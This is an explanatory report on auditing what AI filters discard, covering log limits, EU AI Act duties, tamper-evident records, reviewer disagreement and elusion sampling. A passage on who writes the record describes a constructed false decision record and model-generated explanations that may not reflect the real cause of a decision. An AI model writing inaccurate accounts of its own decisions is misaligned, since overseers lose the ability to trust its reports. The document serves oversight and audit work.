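# Auditing what an AI system filters out: what operators can check beyond the log

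## The difference between recording a filtering decision and judging it

An audit of an AI filter checks whether the filter chose correctly. A filter is any automated step that decides what reaches a person or another system. Some filters select, such as an email service that moves suspected spam to a junk folder. Others rank, such as recruitment software that orders job applicants so that a recruiter need read only the top twenty. Others summarise, such as a tool that turns an hour's meeting into half a page of notes. People use filters so that they can act on the output without seeing the whole input.

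The operator of a filtering system, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for its use, usually keeps a log. The log automatically records that a decision took place, with details such as the time, a reference to the input and the result. An audit goes further and judges the decisions against a stated standard of what mattered. The discard set is everything the filter received and did not pass on. An omission is something missing from the output that, by the standard, should have been there. Most of a discard set is usually material nobody wanted, so auditors can learn little about omissions from its size alone.

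A spam filter's discard set is easy to find because the user can open the junk folder. Ranking software formally discards nothing, but if a recruiter stops at the twentieth name, the discard set is everyone from the twenty-first on. A summary's discard set consists of statements rather than whole documents, and two careful readers may divide the same meeting into different statements.

Items can also drop out at several points in one system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening pipeline. Software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist, from which human recruiters choose. Extraction remains difficult because CV layouts vary so much. If the software misreads an applicant's work history, the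 applicant will get a low score, and a log of scores will show that score but not the misreading.

### What a perfect log leaves unknown

Suppose a company's security software receives 10,000 alerts in a month. It passes 200 to human analysts and closes the other 9,800. The analysts investigate the 200, find that 150 are real, and enter their findings in the log, which is complete and accurate.

| | Important (real) | Not important (false alarm) | Total |
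|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | a = 150 | b = 50 | 200 |
| Dropped | c = unknown | d = unknown | 9,800 |

Three measures can be calculated from this table. Precision is the share of passed-on items that were important. Recall is the share of all important items that the filter passed on. Elusion is the share of discarded items that were important.

- Precision = a / (a + b) = 150 / 200 = 75%
- Recall = a / (a + c) = 150 / (150 + c)
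- Elusion = c / (c + d) = c / 9,800

The operator can calculate precision because the analysts labelled everything that reached them. Nobody has labelled the 9,800 closed alerts, so c is unknown and so are recall and elusion. The possible answers lie far apart:

| Real alerts among the 9,800 closed | Elusion | Recall | Share of all 10,000 decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
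| 50 | 0.5% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 50% | 98.0% |
| 450 | 4.6% | 25% | 95.0% |

The log is identical in all four rows. A low elusion rate can mislead when the discard set is large. In the third row, the software missed half of the real alerts, although 98.5% of its closures were correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because software that closed all 10,000 of the month's alerts, including the 300 real ones, would have been right 97% of the time.

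*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if two possible histories would leave exactly the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, then no sound procedure that reads only those records can confirm or refute the claim. Zhao's example is an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) that sends emails and leaves one out of its log. The security log has no such gap, but the same reasoning applies. The claim "The software closed no real alerts" is true in the first row of the table and false in the other three.

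One real alert among the closed alerts is enough to refute the claim, but to confirm it outright, the operator would need evidence about all 9,800. A random sample can still give an estimate with a known margin of error.

Vendors sometimes offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. A common design is the hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits are visible. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. An independent log like this would help the security company establish that all 10,000 alerts arrived and that the software dealt with each one, but it would contain no judgement on which alerts were real.

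### Four questions about a discard set

An operator can tell from the log what the filter dropped if the log covers every input, including the dropped ones, and if the inputs still exist. If the company deleted an alert after thirty days, for example, its reference number no longer lets the operator look it up.

Whether a log can explain why a filter dropped an item depends on how much the log records. A rule-based filter can log the rule that applied, whereas a bare score from a statistical model gives no comparable reason. *Brain API* (2026) compared a conventional log of admitted and rejected requests with a fuller decision record, and found that an auditor could answer two of six questions from the log and all six from the decision record. The log covered the reasons for rejection but lacked, among other things, the alternatives the system had considered and whether an acceptable one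 had been available.

No log entry, however detailed, can show whether a filter was right to drop an item, because that depends on a fact about the item itself, such as whether an alert was a real intrusion or whether an applicant could have done the job. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, similarly distinguishes producing records from producing findings, and argues that a record can support a finding only if it contains the information that determines whether the finding is true. For instance, a log may establish that an agent sent a message without establishing whether the message contained legally protected data. Janssen's argument is conceptual, and the planned experiment with expert panels has no results yet.

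The last question is whether the mistakes are systematic, meaning that they fall more heavily on one kind of information, source or person than chance would explain. Logs can mislead here because they show patterns in everything the filter dropped, not just in what it dropped by mistake. Suppose the security software closes 99% of alerts from a branch office and 97% of those from headquarters. The branch office may generate more false alarms, or the software may be missing real attacks there. To find out, operators need enough labeled dropped alerts from both places to compare the error rates.

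Few operators ask the third question unprompted, because omissions attract little attention. If a meeting agreed a budget of £14,000 and the notes record it as £40,000, anyone who attended can spot the error and object. If the notes omit the budget, every line is still correct, and a reader who was absent has no reason to suspect that it was discussed. Finding the omission means going back to the recording, which the notes were meant to make unnecessary.

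Feedback is lopsided in the same way. False alarms take up analysts' time, so they complain, and operators soon hear about poor precision. If the software closes a real alert, nobody complains until the intrusion is discovered some other way. An applicant ranked 180th doesn't get the job, so the employer never learns how well that person would have done it. An operator who tunes a filter only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it pass on less and less.

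### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Punzi and colleagues note that Annex III expressly covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". An office spam filter would not be classed as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. An operator will usually be a deployer.

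The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition against a database. Those logs must include "the input data for which the search has led to a match". The list does not mention inputs that produced no match, so a log containing only the minimum would hold no image of a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

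Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, who must also assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use".

The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight requires that overseers can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no equivalent check applies to a missed match.

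None of these four articles expressly requires anyone to examine what a filter dropped. Article 14 comes closest with its wording on "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", since a run of missed applicants could reasonably count as a dysfunction. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could make a regular check of the discard set binding on its customers by writing it into those instructions. Article 15 requires accuracy, and a provider could choose to measure recall as part of meeting that requirement. All of this depends on how providers, regulators and courts interpret the articles' general language.

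Compliance tools so far reflect the narrower reading. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways companies fall short of the Act. Its five logging gaps are missing events, missing fields, short retention, manual logging and logs that aren't linked to the system's version. Its five oversight gaps include missing override controls and badly informed staff. A company could close all ten without looking at its discard set. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and timestamps record too little, but it mostly proposes adding records of how people and the system shared the work, including who made the final decision.

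The duties also do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review), and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

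Voluntary guidance goes somewhat further than the Act. In May 2026 an international scientific meeting in Singapore led to a set of research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion document on managing the risks of AI agents. The companion document treats auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions, and ties it closely to logging. Besides inputs and outputs, it recommends that developers log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. It also recommends interfaces through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. A record of rejected plans would help explain why an agent ignored a document, but it would not establish whether the document mattered, and the guidance on auditability includes no step for checking this.

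### Whether a log and a human decision-maker are enough

Many operators rely on a log and a person who makes the final decision, for good reasons. Logging takes almost no effort once the software is set up to do it, whereas labelling 9,800 closed alerts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours every month. When an intrusion comes to light, an investigator can search the log to check whether the warning arrived, when the software closed it and, if the log includes this, which version was running. This can confirm a suspected omission, and without a log the investigation might fail at the first step. The person making the final decision catches mistakes among the items that got through. For example, an analyst dismisses the 50 false alarms, and a recruiter rejects the unsuitable candidate whom the software ranked third.

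The analyst and the recruiter both work with what the filter passes on, so they can override an output but not an omission they do not know about. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias and divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness does not solve this problem, because even a recruiter who distrusts the shortlist has no other names to consider. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart is not an oversight control and that real evidence of oversight includes a defined trigger for intervening. A dropped item rarely sets off any trigger that a reviewer can see.

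Investigation after the fact also starts only after someone notices the harm in some other way. Some harms, such as the loss of a good applicant, may never be noticed. Others take more than six months to surface, and by then an operator that keeps log entries only for the legal minimum may have deleted the relevant one.

Keeping more data is only a partial remedy. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* found that AI agents' detailed traces mostly help developers to reproduce failures and evaluators to score tasks. Traces that are complete for those purposes may still omit who authorised an action or whether it involved private data. Retaining everything also exposes workers' activity and personal records to people who don't need them, so the paper recommends extracting only the evidence that a dispute requires. For a filter, this creates a conflict between privacy and auditing, because nobody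 can label a dropped item once the operator has deleted it.

On balance, the log is necessary and the human decision-maker is useful, but together they check precision far better than recall. The operator can check recall better by also giving a person access to the discard set. For example, a security team could have an analyst investigate a random sample of closed alerts each week as if they had come through the filter, and record which ones the software should have passed on.

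## What to keep and what to measure against before an audit begins

Before an analyst re-investigates a sample of closed alerts, the operator has to have kept a record of the software's inputs and actions, and written a standard for which alerts it should have passed on. The analyst may have nothing left to investigate without the record, and may call an alert important that a colleague would have closed if there is no written standard.

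### What has to survive

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The item, as the filter received it | Judge whether it mattered | Usually the most storage and the greatest privacy risk |
| The alternatives the filter could have chosen | See what took the item's place and whether a better choice was open | Little storage if the record points to items already on file, but a ranking of people exposes everyone in it |
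| The score and the cutoff | Tell a near miss from a distant one, and work out what a lower cutoff would have let through | A few bytes, though a score about a person is personal data |
| The stated reason | Group drops by reason and look for misapplied rules | Little storage, but the text may repeat private details |
| The versions of the model and prompt | Trace errors to the change that introduced them | Almost nothing if the operator archives each version once |
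| Settings and any other material the filter consulted | Run the decision again | Sometimes more storage than the item itself, and the material may be confidential |

The filtered item itself is the one thing an auditor can't do without. For example, an analyst can still investigate a closed alert that has no score, reason or version. Some items need to be kept in more than one form. To find a misread CV, an auditor needs both the original file and the text the software extracted from it.

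Some filters handle so little data that storage is a small problem. If each alert takes up five kilobytes, the security company's 10,000 alerts a month need about 50 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute of phone video. Recordings of every meeting in a large firm need far more.

Privacy is often the harder limit, since a recruitment filter's discard set contains applications from people the employer turned down. An operator can reduce the exposure by keeping a random share of inputs in full, say one in twenty, and only the short fields for the rest. The choice must not depend on the filter's score or on anyone's opinion of the item, or the sample will not be representative. However, anyone who later investigates a particular complaint will probably find that the item has been deleted. A digital fingerprint of the deleted item can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody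 can reconstruct the item from it.

Rerunning a decision lets an auditor test whether an error came from the model, the prompt or the surrounding material. Unlike fixed rules, a language model may not give the same result each time, and a vendor may withdraw the version that made the decision. A good record therefore also includes a note of which parts can't be repeated.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a general test for decision records. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true, but the decision it describes need not be correct. In one of Brandes's constructed examples, a system flags a change to a clinical trial's registration under a rule that covers only changes made after enrolment began. The record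 passes every automatic check, but it gives both dates, so a reader who applies the rule can see that the change came before enrolment and should not have been flagged under that rule.

### How fuller records have performed in tests

In Alexander Chernov's *Brain API*, six of an auditor's questions could be answered from a decision record and two from an ordinary log. The comparison used a prototype that chooses between possible actions under written policies. The test cases came from Gatekeeper, a public library of rules about what software may run on a group of servers. Ten of its policies come with one sample configuration that complies and one that does not. The prototype had to choose between the two, while the conventional checker received one, admitted or rejected it, and logged the verdict with an explanation.

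Chernov then asked what an auditor could learn from each record alone:

| Question | Decision record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

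Part of the gap comes from the systems themselves rather than their records. The checker was never given a second option, so no log of its work could have included one. Logs from alert software that handles each alert separately would have a similar limit.

The last question matters most for an audit. Chernov derived the decision again in all ten cases by taking the candidates that the record marked as compliant and picking the one with the highest score. This confirmed that each choice followed from the recorded scores and verdicts, but it could not show that they were right. Ten decisions is a small number, as the paper acknowledges, and Chernov built the system, wrote the questions and judged the answers. The prototype's records also fell short of the paper's specification, because they identified the request only by a reference and left out the conditions under which the decision was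 made.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that companies should design audit records as evidence rather than as logs with a compliance label. In an ordinary log, each piece of code records whatever its programmer thought useful for debugging, and nothing guarantees that the entries are complete. An outside investigator may see only some of them, long after they were written.

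Tallam's design sends every action through one decision point, which issues a record in a fixed format. The record lists the people and agents whose authority the action relied on, the decision, the policy clauses that produced it, and whether the enforcing systems carried it out. Cross-references between records let an investigator tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened. The investigator can also detect later edits from digital signatures and deletions from a hash chain.

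To test the chain, Tallam deleted one record at random from a sealed log and repeated this 2,000 times. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those that removed the last entry, because no later entry referred to it. Adding a periodic signed statement of where the chain ended raised detection to 100%. The 88.2% figure depends on the log's length, which determines how often a random deletion hits the last entry. Someone hiding a recent decision would cut off the end of the log rather than delete at random. The test used Tallam's own software with simulated agents.

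Completeness in this design means that every decision at the decision point has a record. If the filter loses an item before that point, for instance because it cannot open an attachment, the item may leave no trace. An operator can look for such losses by using separate software to count items at intake and comparing that count with the number of records.

Tamper-evidence can also conflict with privacy. Tallam notes that deleting old records breaks the chain unless the operator keeps proofs for the deleted ones. If the operator stores the items separately and puts only their fingerprints in the chain, it can delete a rejected applicant's CV on schedule without breaking the chain.

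### Billions of records without the items

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a very large collection of records of moderation decisions, but the records omit the moderated content. When an online platform removes or restricts a post, a product listing or an account, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons and submit the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. A moderation system is a filter because it decides what other users see, and the removed posts are its discard set. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

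In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous six months. The platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated. According to a personal project site of the same name, the raw files total about four terabytes and a few marketplaces dominate, with Google Shopping alone delisting products hundreds of millions of times a month.

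Each statement follows a schema of 35 fields, including the type of content, the rule, the facts behind the decision, the restriction with its dates and territory, and the use of automation. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this. The paper also cites earlier research that found most submissions report only a breach of the platform's terms.

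Brandes compared the schema with ten questions that a decision record should answer. The schema covers four in full and two in part. It has no field for why the case was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The law requires the statement to the user to include information on redress, but the public entry has no field for it. Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 statements, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements came from a single day.

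Researchers have compared platforms with one another, and each platform's database entries with its other publications. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites an earlier finding that social media platforms comply formally but omit many optional details. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a platform that entered no automated actions in the database, although its own transparency reports indicated some.

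The European Commission has since aligned the categories in the two kinds of report, which makes such checks easier, but the contradictions persist. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube reported orders of magnitude more actions on their own initiative in their transparency reports than in the database. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also reported much more automation there, which is a reason for caution about the 43% figure.

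The database cannot show whether the platforms removed the right items. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists missing information about the moderated content among the weaknesses that earlier studies found. A researcher can count the listings that a marketplace removed as unsafe but cannot inspect one to judge whether the removal was right. Researchers also cannot calculate removal rates from the database, so they cannot tell whether a platform with many removals is strict or just large. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), a study of eight platforms over 100 days, had to use a proxy to put the number of removals in proportion because the platforms did not publish how much content users had posted. The study also had no outside platform data with which to validate the entries.

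The Commission has good reason to keep personal data out of a public database, but a private operator auditing its own filter can keep the items in a restricted store and publish only the statistics.

### Who writes the record, and whether its reasons are real

In many systems the filter writes its own log, so a fault or deception in the filter can also affect the evidence about it. Brandes constructed a false record of a decision on a disputed label to show how little automatic checks can help. One human annotator and one model had dissented, but the false record listed both as agreeing and called the decision unanimous. It passed all four of Brandes's checks, which cover structure, required fields, content and internal consistency. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written, such as the annotation platform's own, would have exposed it.

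Simpler checks are even weaker. One check tested only whether the required sections were present, and it accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty.

People falsify records too. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some respondents described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An independent log guards against this only if the team that runs the filter cannot change the log.

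Stated reasons need separate scrutiny. When a fixed rule rejects an item, as in Chernov's prototype, the rule named in the record is the cause. But when a language model closes an alert and adds an explanation, it generates the explanation as it does any other text, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to describe what produced the decision.

Suppose the model closes an alert and writes that the traffic came from a known security scanner. That may be true but have had no influence on the decision, if the model tends to close every short alert or every alert from a particular branch office. The operator can test the explanation by replacing the scanner's address with an unfamiliar one and rerunning the decision several times. If the model still closes the alert, the scanner was not decisive. If the model is asked for its reason before it decides, the reason can influence the decision, but the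 model may still leave out something that mattered more.

Courts have long had a similar problem with officials. In 2020, Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held that judges should review an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and should be suspicious of reasons it supplies later. Recording a filter's reason when it decides prevents a reason from being invented later, but the recorded reason may still be false. Stock phrases are another warning sign. Five example records that came with Brandes's own format covered five different fields, yet all gave the same text on how to challenge the decision. Software can find such repetition only by comparing records.

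Auditors can still use stated reasons to decide where to look. For example, a sudden rise in closures attributed to "known scanner" is worth investigating whether or not that was the real reason.

### Three ways to define what should have got through

The most direct standard is the operator's written instructions. If they require the software to pass on every attempted intrusion, a closed alert about one is an omission. This standard is easy to apply, and a vendor can't easily object to it, but it only measures whether the software followed the instructions. If the instructions don't mention staff who copy customer files before resigning, a filter that closes every alert about this still gets a perfect score.

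An experienced analyst can recognise a dangerous alert that no rule covers, but expert judgement is less consistent than rules because another analyst may judge the same alert differently.

A third standard is whether the item would have changed the later decision. This standard is the closest to what the operator cares about but the hardest to apply, because someone has to restore the dropped item and repeat the decision. The result also depends on what else got through. If two alerts describe the same attack, the filter can safely drop either one but not both, and an auditor who tests each alert by adding it to a file that already contains the other will conclude that neither mattered. The standard can also be unfair to people, since an employer that interviews ten applicants and hires an excellent one may see no harm in having overlooked another who was just as good.

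Lawyers face a version of this choice. In a civil lawsuit in the United States and many other common-law countries, each side must give the other certain documents, and often uses software to help select them. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that US federal rules cover anything relevant to a party's claim or defence. England and Wales use a narrower test, broadly limited to documents that a party relies on or that help or harm someone's case. The US test puts more weight on recall, while the narrower test arguably puts more on precision.

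The choice of standard can change a filter's score a lot. Suppose the alert software passed on 150 real alerts and closed another 150. Measured against an instruction to pass on every real alert, its recall is 50%. But suppose 60 of the alerts it passed on changed what the analysts did, and only 10 of the closed ones would have, because the other 140 repeated attacks the analysts already knew about. Measured by effect, recall is 60 out of 70, or 86%. Both figures are correct, so an operator who quotes one needs to say which standard it used.

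### How far expert reviewers disagree

Legal document review has some of the best evidence on how consistently people apply a standard of importance. Percentage agreement is misleading here for the same reason that accuracy is misleading for a filter. If two reviewers each read the same 10,000 documents and mark 200 as relevant, with 100 in common, they agree on 98% of the documents, mostly because both rejected the same 9,700. Yet each reviewer rejected half of the documents that the other marked relevant.

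Researchers therefore use stricter measures. One is positive agreement, also called mutual F1. It is twice the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant, divided by the sum of the two reviewers' totals. In this example it is 200 / 400, or 0.5. Another is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

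Two reviewers who each marked 2% of the documents at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so an observed agreement of 98% gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

Oard and Webber's survey of six studies found values close to those in this made-up case, with an average mutual F1 of about 0.5 (ranging from 0.33 to 0.76) and an average kappa of about 0.4. The averages are rough because the studies used different documents and sampling methods. Agreement depended more on the topic than on which two people reviewed the documents. Reviewers might agree more often on security alerts than on legal documents, since an investigation can often establish whether an attack took place, but an operator should measure agreement before relying on it.

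Expertise and instructions helped less than one might expect. In one study, law students and library science students agreed with the official judgements about equally well. In another, detailed written guidelines did not increase the agreement between two reviewers. In a study of related search tasks, reviewers changed their own answers about 15% of the time when they judged the same document again.

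Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, put the limit somewhat higher. They estimate that a second competent team will mark as relevant at most about 70% of the documents the first team did. In their view, this reflects the subjectivity of relevance and need not mean that either team did poor work. An earlier study of theirs, which Oard and Webber describe, suggests a larger role for plain mistakes. They re-examined judgements that a senior lawyer had overturned on appeal and found that the lawyer was clearly right in almost nine cases out of ten, and that the matter was arguable in only about one in twenty. But participants had been told to appeal only against clear errors, so those cases are weak evidence about ordinary disagreements.

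Taking more care can reduce mistakes, but someone has to settle real differences of opinion. In a series of public tests of legal search methods, teams could consult a lawyer whose view of relevance was final. Some reached F1 scores above 0.8, although an earlier study had estimated a realistic ceiling of 0.65. Being able to ask questions seems to have helped where written guidelines alone had not.

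The final authority can be swayed, however. In 2009, teams attached arguments to their appeals and won 78% of them. In 2010, the organisers withheld the arguments from the lawyers, and the success rate fell to 38%. Other things changed between the two years, but the drop is a good reason to hide a filter's stated reason from the people checking its decisions.

### What disagreement does to a measured error rate

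If two competent teams agree on only 70% of relevant documents, a filter that perfectly reproduced one team's judgements would score about 70% recall against the other's. Grossman and Cormack therefore warn against treating 70% as a universal pass mark or 100% as a realistic target. A figure close to 100% may even mean that the standard was not independent, for example because the reviewers could see the filter's decisions.

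Recall also falls with each stage of review that misses relevant items. If software finds 70% of the relevant documents and a human reviewer then recognises 70% of those, the combined recall is 49%. At the security company, the software can pass on a real alert that an analyst then dismisses.

Reviewers' mistakes distort elusion in a less obvious way, because real alerts are so rare in the discard set. The measured share of real alerts is:

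measured share = true share × (1 − β) + (1 − true share) × α

Here β is the proportion of real alerts that reviewers miss, and α is the proportion of false alarms that they call real. Suppose 50 of the 9,800 closed alerts were real, reviewers label all 9,800, and there is no doubt about the 150 real alerts that the software forwarded.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Closed alerts they label real | Measured elusion | Measured recall |
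|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5% | 75% |
| Miss 30% of real alerts | 35 | 0.4% | 81% |
| Call 1% of false alarms real | about 148 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Both | about 133 | 1.4% | 53% |

Even when reviewers correctly label 99% of false alarms, their mistakes can make the software appear to have missed half of the real alerts when it missed a quarter. Oard and Webber stress that mistaking false alarms for real alerts and mistaking real alerts for false alarms do not simply cancel out. Labelling more alerts does not fix this, because it reduces only sampling uncertainty.

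Second opinions help. The easiest approach is to have another analyst recheck every closed alert that the first one labelled real, since there will be few of them. This only catches false alarms mislabelled as real, so the operator should also have a random sample of the "false alarm" labels rechecked. Grossman and Cormack suggest a majority vote of three reviewers, though they say this rarely happens in practice. They also advise mixing items the system passed on with items it dropped, so reviewers can't tell which is which.

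Comparisons are safer to rely on than absolute figures. An operator choosing between two versions of a filter can have the same reviewers judge both by the same standard. If one version does much better, that is good evidence that its recall is higher, even if neither recall figure is exact.

### A written standard for an alert filter

For the security company, a usable standard could fit on one page:

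1. The filter should pass on any alert caused by someone gaining, or trying to gain, access without permission. Exercises by the company's own test team do not count.
2. The filter may close a repeat alert if an analyst already has an open case on the same source and the same machine.
3. Reviewers use everything now known to decide whether the alert was real. They note separately whether the alert contained enough information for the filter to tell.
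4. Reviewers who cannot decide within 30 minutes mark the alert "unclear". The audit reports its results twice, counting unclear alerts first as real and then as false alarms.
5. A real alert is serious if it would have led an analyst to isolate a machine, reset a password or warn a customer.
6. Two reviewers label each alert separately, without seeing the filter's decision, score or reason. The head of incident response settles disagreements and adds each ruling to a shared list.
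7. If the rules allow the filter to close an alert that a reviewer would have wanted to see, the reviewer follows the rules and reports the gap.

The first two rules are written instructions. The fifth accounts for the effect on later decisions without requiring anyone to repeat those decisions. The seventh uses expert judgement to improve the rules, but not to calculate the current error rate. Audits of AI-written clinical notes can be more detailed, with an answer key for each consultation and several grades of severity.

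The operator should write and date each version of the standard before anyone looks at the results. If a later version changes what counts as a repeat alert, recall may rise or fall even though the filter has not changed. Relabelling part of an earlier sample under the new rules will show how much of the difference comes from the change in wording.

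## Estimating how much was missed by sampling what was discarded

With a written standard in place, the security company's analysts can label a random sample of the 9,800 closed alerts to estimate how many were real. The sample has to come from the closed alerts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no number of labels on the items a filter passed on can put a useful limit on what it missed. As with the log, the same 200 labels on alerts the software passed on could come from a company whose closed alerts were all false alarms or from one whose closed alerts were all attacks.

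### The elusion test

The best-developed method comes from lawsuits. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, lawyers read from the top, and at some point they stop. The unread documents are the discard set. An elusion test checks them in five steps:

1. Freeze the discard set, so that nobody adds or removes documents during the test.
2. Draw a random sample in which every discarded document has the same chance of selection.
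3. Have reviewers label each sampled document as relevant or not.
4. Divide the number of relevant documents by the sample size to estimate elusion, and calculate a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.
5. Multiply both ends of the interval by the size of the discard set to get a range for the number missed, then calculate recall as found / (found + missed).

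In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article for the e-discovery specialists' association ACEDS, Lilith Bat-Leah gives an example in which lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They sample 1,078 of the unread documents and find 3 relevant ones.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.06% | 0.28% | 0.81% |
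| Relevant documents missed | 60 | 278 | 810 |
| Recall | 99% | 94% | 83% |

The ends of this interval match those given by the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from binomial probabilities. There would be only a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer relevant documents in a sample of this size if elusion were 0.81%, and the same chance of finding three or more if it were 0.06%.

Bat-Leah chose the sample size by working backwards from a minimum recall of 75%. With 4,000 relevant documents found, the lawyers could miss at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the discard set. Bat-Leah expected an elusion rate of about 0.65% and looked for the smallest sample that would keep the top of the confidence interval below 1.33%. That sample was 1,078 documents, of which up to seven could be relevant without the interval exceeding the limit.

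Many reviewers instead use a standard 95% confidence level and 5% margin of error, which gives a sample of 383 here. Suppose that sample contains five relevant documents, which puts the number missed between 400 and 3,000. If the lawyers had found 30,000 relevant documents, recall would be between 91% and 99%. If they had found only 4,000, it would be between 57% and 91%. A 5% margin of error can therefore leave recall very uncertain when relevant documents are scarce.

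### Why rare items defeat simple sampling

Suppose a larger company's software closes a million alerts, of which 20 are real. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of containing even one of them:

1 − (1 − 20/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

The analysts will almost certainly find nothing, and a clean sample tells them less than it seems to. If a share p of the closed alerts were real, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the clean sample leaves plausible:

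p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a sample of 1,000, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or at most 3,000 real alerts in the million discarded. If the software had forwarded 80 real alerts and discarded 20, its true recall would be 80%, but the company could show only that recall was at least 80 / 3,080, or about 2.6%.

Choosing which items to label more cleverly does not avoid this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari considered every audit that labels discarded items one at a time, including those that choose each item based on earlier results. Any such audit needs on the order of N/m labels to rule out m or more missed items in a discard set of size N. For the million alerts, an audit that can rule out 20 misses with 95% confidence, and that succeeds 95% of the time when there are none, must label at least 45,000 on average. A plain random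 sample needs about 139,000. A better design might therefore cut the number of labels by two thirds, but could not reduce it to 1,000.

The proof requires a guarantee that holds wherever the missed items might be. An operator with good reason to expect them in one part of the discard set can get a more precise estimate by sampling that part more heavily, but the worst-case guarantee still requires as much sampling as before.

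### Sampling by score

Many filters give each item a score and drop those below a cutoff. Items just under the cutoff are more likely to be important than items with very low scores. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the discarded items into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same approach for legal review, where the share of relevant documents in each segment's sample gives an estimate for that segment, and the segment estimates are used to estimate recall.

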